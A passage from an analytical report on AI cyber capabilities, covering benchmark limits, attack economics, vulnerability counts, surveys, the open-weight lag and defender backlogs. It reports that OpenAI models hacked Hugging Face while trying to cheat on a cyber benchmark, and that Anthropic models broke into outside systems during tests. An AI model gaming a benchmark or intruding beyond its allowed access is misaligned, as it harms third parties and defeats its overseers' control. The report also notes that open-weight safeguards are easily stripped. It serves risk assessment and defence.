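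$$(1 - d)^{32}$$

which is 52% if $d$ is 2%, 19% if $d$ is 5% and 3% if $d$ is 10%. Real alarms don't work this evenly, and agents may be able to move more quietly than they do in tests that give them no reason to. Still, an agent that never fails on an unguarded network could fail most of the time on a guarded one.

Tests of single skills are simplified too. ExploitGym switches off the standard protections that make software flaws harder to exploit, according to Epoch AI, though ExploitBench leaves them on. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that current tests cover only the basics and are very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

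Tests also don't measure whether an attack would be profitable. Suppose a criminal could extort $20,000 from a small firm and each attempt had a 3% chance of working. An attempt would then bring in $600 on average. A skilled person who spent 20 hours on it at $120 an hour would lose money, because the labor alone would cost $2,400. An agent run costing $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range, would make a profit on average, and attempts on a thousand such firms would produce about 30 victims. AI could therefore increase harm by making small targets profitable to attack, even if benchmark scores didn't rise. However cheap the agent is, though, the criminal must still negotiate the ransom, launder the money and avoid arrest.

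Some evidence comes from real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark. Epoch AI reports that the models chained at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had compromised outside companies' systems during tests, though it said the models had not found or used any complex vulnerabilities.

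These incidents are strong evidence that the skills agents show in tests don't disappear outside them. We can't calculate a success rate from them, because nobody knows how many similar companies would have kept the agents out. Also, no criminals were involved, and the agents weren't trying to extort money or shut anything down.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Epoch AI separates two skills that an attacker needs. The first is finding a weakness in software, for example by reading the code and noticing that the program can write past the end of its allotted memory. The second is developing an exploit for that weakness, such as an input that corrupts the memory in just the right way to make the computer run the attacker's own code.

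Benchmarks show that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at developing exploits. They are less informative about its ability to find flaws, because no public benchmark of that skill is still hard enough to test the best models. Epoch AI instead looked at how many vulnerabilities organisations reported after some of them got access to the model.

It counted entries from 21 large software and hardware organisations in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public register of software flaws. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI later reported totals of about 1,550 for June and 2,500 for July. The highest monthly total before the Mythos Preview announcement was about 490.

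Counts from all organisations that report to the register, in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), show a similar rise.

| Month | High- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published |
|---|---|
| Average month of 2024 | 1,464 |
| Average month of 2025 | 1,634 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 |
| May 2026 | 3,247 |
| July 2026 | 5,422 |
| September 2026 | 7,749 |
| October 2026 | 8,491 |

These numbers count publicly disclosed flaws, not attacks, and most of the flaws were disclosed so that people could fix them. The numbers are also a noisy measure of discovery, because they go by publication date and reporting habits differ. For example, Linux developers began registering thousands of old bug fixes in 2024.

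The increase doesn't show how much better the new models are at finding flaws, either. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software, and OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. This much extra searching would have raised the number of reported flaws even if the models had not improved. The start-up AISLE claims that small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, though it may be easier to recognise a flaw than to find it in a large program.

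Tests on curl, a widely used code library, support the same conclusion. Curl is among the most heavily audited software in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before they tried Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

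Firefox is a counterexample. The Decoder reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but extra effort alone probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference.

The two cases may differ because curl had few flaws left to find. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings from Claude models that they reviewed for Anthropic (2026), but only one in five of the model's findings on curl was correct, probably because it had run short of real flaws. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, both of which save human reviewers time.

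### Have attacks become more common?

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026. They detected no increase in the share who had experienced one since around the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This is good evidence against a sudden, broad wave of attacks on ordinary Americans over the summer.

However, a poll like this can easily miss a rise in rare incidents. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that 10% of US adults had at some point been hit by ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until they pay. If those cases were spread evenly over ten years, about one adult in 400 would be hit in any three-month period. A poll of 2,000 people would then find about five victims. If the number of attacks doubled, it would find about ten, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. (The 2,000 is an assumption, but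 a separate Epoch AI and Ipsos survey, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), had 2,015 respondents.)

Common incidents present a different problem, because surveys can miss an increase in them. In June, 58% of US adults told pollsters that they received suspected scam attempts every day (AP-NORC, *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, 2026). Someone who received five attempts a day would give the same answer if criminals used AI to send ten.

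Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April, so the baseline already includes any harm they had caused by June. Companies also restricted their most capable models during the period the poll covers. Mythos Preview went only to selected partners, and Fable 5 had very strict safeguards against cyber misuse. We therefore can't infer from a flat result what would happen if everyone had unrestricted access.

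Polls of individuals also miss most attacks on organisations. A patient whose operation is postponed may never learn that someone hacked the hospital, and a government that steals a company's documents tries to hide the theft.

In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI is accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats", as Uren (2026) reports in a Lawfare newsletter. They want organisations to prepare for attackers who need less skill and exploit new flaws sooner. The agencies can see classified evidence, but they also issue such warnings to get organisations to act before harm occurs, so the warning is weak evidence of how much harm has already occurred.

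Investigators have documented real misuse. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes a large state-backed campaign that Anthropic uncovered through its customer usage records. Google's threat researchers have found malicious software that requests new code from a language model during an attack, and criminals who sell access to models with their safeguards disabled. But a study of criminals' online discussions from the first half of 2025 found that criminals were generally sceptical that AI was useful for attacks, though models have improved a great deal since then.

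Cases like these prove that attackers use AI, but we can't tell from them how much harm it adds, because some of the attacks would have happened without it. They are also a small and skewed sample. The analysis cites a US Department of Justice estimate that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. Investigators often don't look closely enough to tell whether the attacker used AI, and sophisticated attackers rarely discuss their methods in public forums. The lack of a measured rise in harm therefore gives some reassurance about mass attacks on individuals, but very little about skilled attacks on organisations.

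### How soon do attackers get the same abilities?

Attackers who can't access the best closed models can use open-weight ones. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months, based on the Cyber-ECI score of GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

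AISI gives a range because it used two kinds of test. The previous version, GLM-5.2, came out in June and matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks. On the simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has few such networks. Open-weight models' general lag is shorter, averaging four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so their developers may be finding it harder to catch up on long attacks than on most other tasks.

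Uren argues that progress in open-weight models has already made the debate over restricting Mythos irrelevant. This goes further than the government evaluations. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

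If the time horizon of the best closed models doubles every 4.7 months and open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, the closed models' horizon is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If closed models stopped improving today, open-weight models could still extend their horizon by that factor before they caught up. If closed models only slowed down, attackers who rely on open-weight models would notice no change for the first 4 to 7 months. This assumes that the lag stays the same. A chip shortage that slowed the leading companies could also slow the developers of open-weight models, who would have less to copy as well.

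Lower prices widen access further. AISI compared the costs of tasks that both models in a pair always solved. The average cost per task was $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2; in another pair, it was $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker's actual costs would differ, but the 45-fold gap in the second pair is large enough that DeepSeek V4-Pro would probably still be cheaper.

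Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, block requests and ban users, but these measures don't work on models that people have downloaded. AISI says that people with a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests, and safeguards barely hindered AISI's own tests of recent open-weight models. A security specialist quoted in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* points out that developers can never add a filter to copies already downloaded.

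A well-funded attacker may also lag by less than the published estimates suggest, because it can train an open-weight model further on its own cyber tasks. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, discussed in a ChinaTalk interview how governments might turn models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons this way.

As open-weight models become good enough for most attacks, outsiders will also find it harder to see what attackers do. The most detailed evidence of misuse comes from AI companies' records of customer activity, which don't cover models that attackers run on their own machines. Documented misuse could therefore fall even if actual misuse rises.

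### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Defenders use the same models and have some advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, and a single fix can protect every user who installs it. Some also got the best models through Glasswing and Daybreak, months before attackers could have anything similar. The ChinaTalk interview presents AI as having favoured defenders so far, partly because they have fixed so many bugs. Saxe has since co-founded a security company, so he has an interest in the question, but the polls don't contradict that view.

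Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Axios reports that high costs and limited access to the best cyber models have kept many defenders from using AI at scale. Microsoft, Google and Cisco have released or backed smaller, specialised models, which should help more defenders use AI.

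Whether defenders can use up the supply of easy bugs depends on how fast new ones appear. Suppose developers add $n$ flaws to a program each month, and defenders find and fix a fraction $f$ of the flaws that remain. The number of flaws then settles at

$$\frac{n}{f}$$

If 10 new flaws appear each month and 5% of unfixed flaws are fixed each month, the number of unfixed flaws settles at 200. If AI raises the share fixed to 10%, the number falls towards 100, but takes more than six months to get halfway there. Defenders have about that long before open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones. If developers also use AI to write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, the number returns to 200.

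Finding flaws has sped up much more than fixing them. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) recorded the totals from Anthropic's programme for open-source software around the start of September, and Anthropic published new totals two months later.

| Anthropic's findings in open-source software | Around 1 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 421 | 629 |
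| Share fixed | 18% | 12% |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,879 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month over this period. At that rate, they would need more than three and a half years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The true backlog of serious flaws is smaller than 4,458, because Anthropic sent many reports without an independent check, some of the flaws are minor, and maintainers may have fixed some without Anthropic knowing. But more reports are coming, because Claude models had produced almost 38,000 possible findings by November and outside firms had reviewed about 6,400 of them. Anthropic says this human review limits how many it can report.

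The same bottleneck makes it hard to tell whether easy bugs are running out. In Epoch AI's count of all reporting organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities rose by 30% in August and by 10% in each of the next two months. In the first three weeks of November, it was on course to roughly equal October's total. The slowdown could mean that defenders have found most of what current models can find, or that the people who check and publish findings can't work any faster. Anthropic's queue of unreviewed findings supports the second explanation.

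Large companies can usually fix their own products quickly, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Others have fewer staff and can't easily shut down a system to update it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, singles out open-source projects, small and medium-sized businesses and local utilities as needing public money for this work. A critic of open-weight releases quoted by The Next Web similarly says that hospitals can't change their defences in a week, whereas a ransomware gang can change its tactics in that time.

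When other people find bugs, the danger to these organisations can even increase for a while. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and a model that is good at developing exploits can help them attack anyone who hasn't installed the update.
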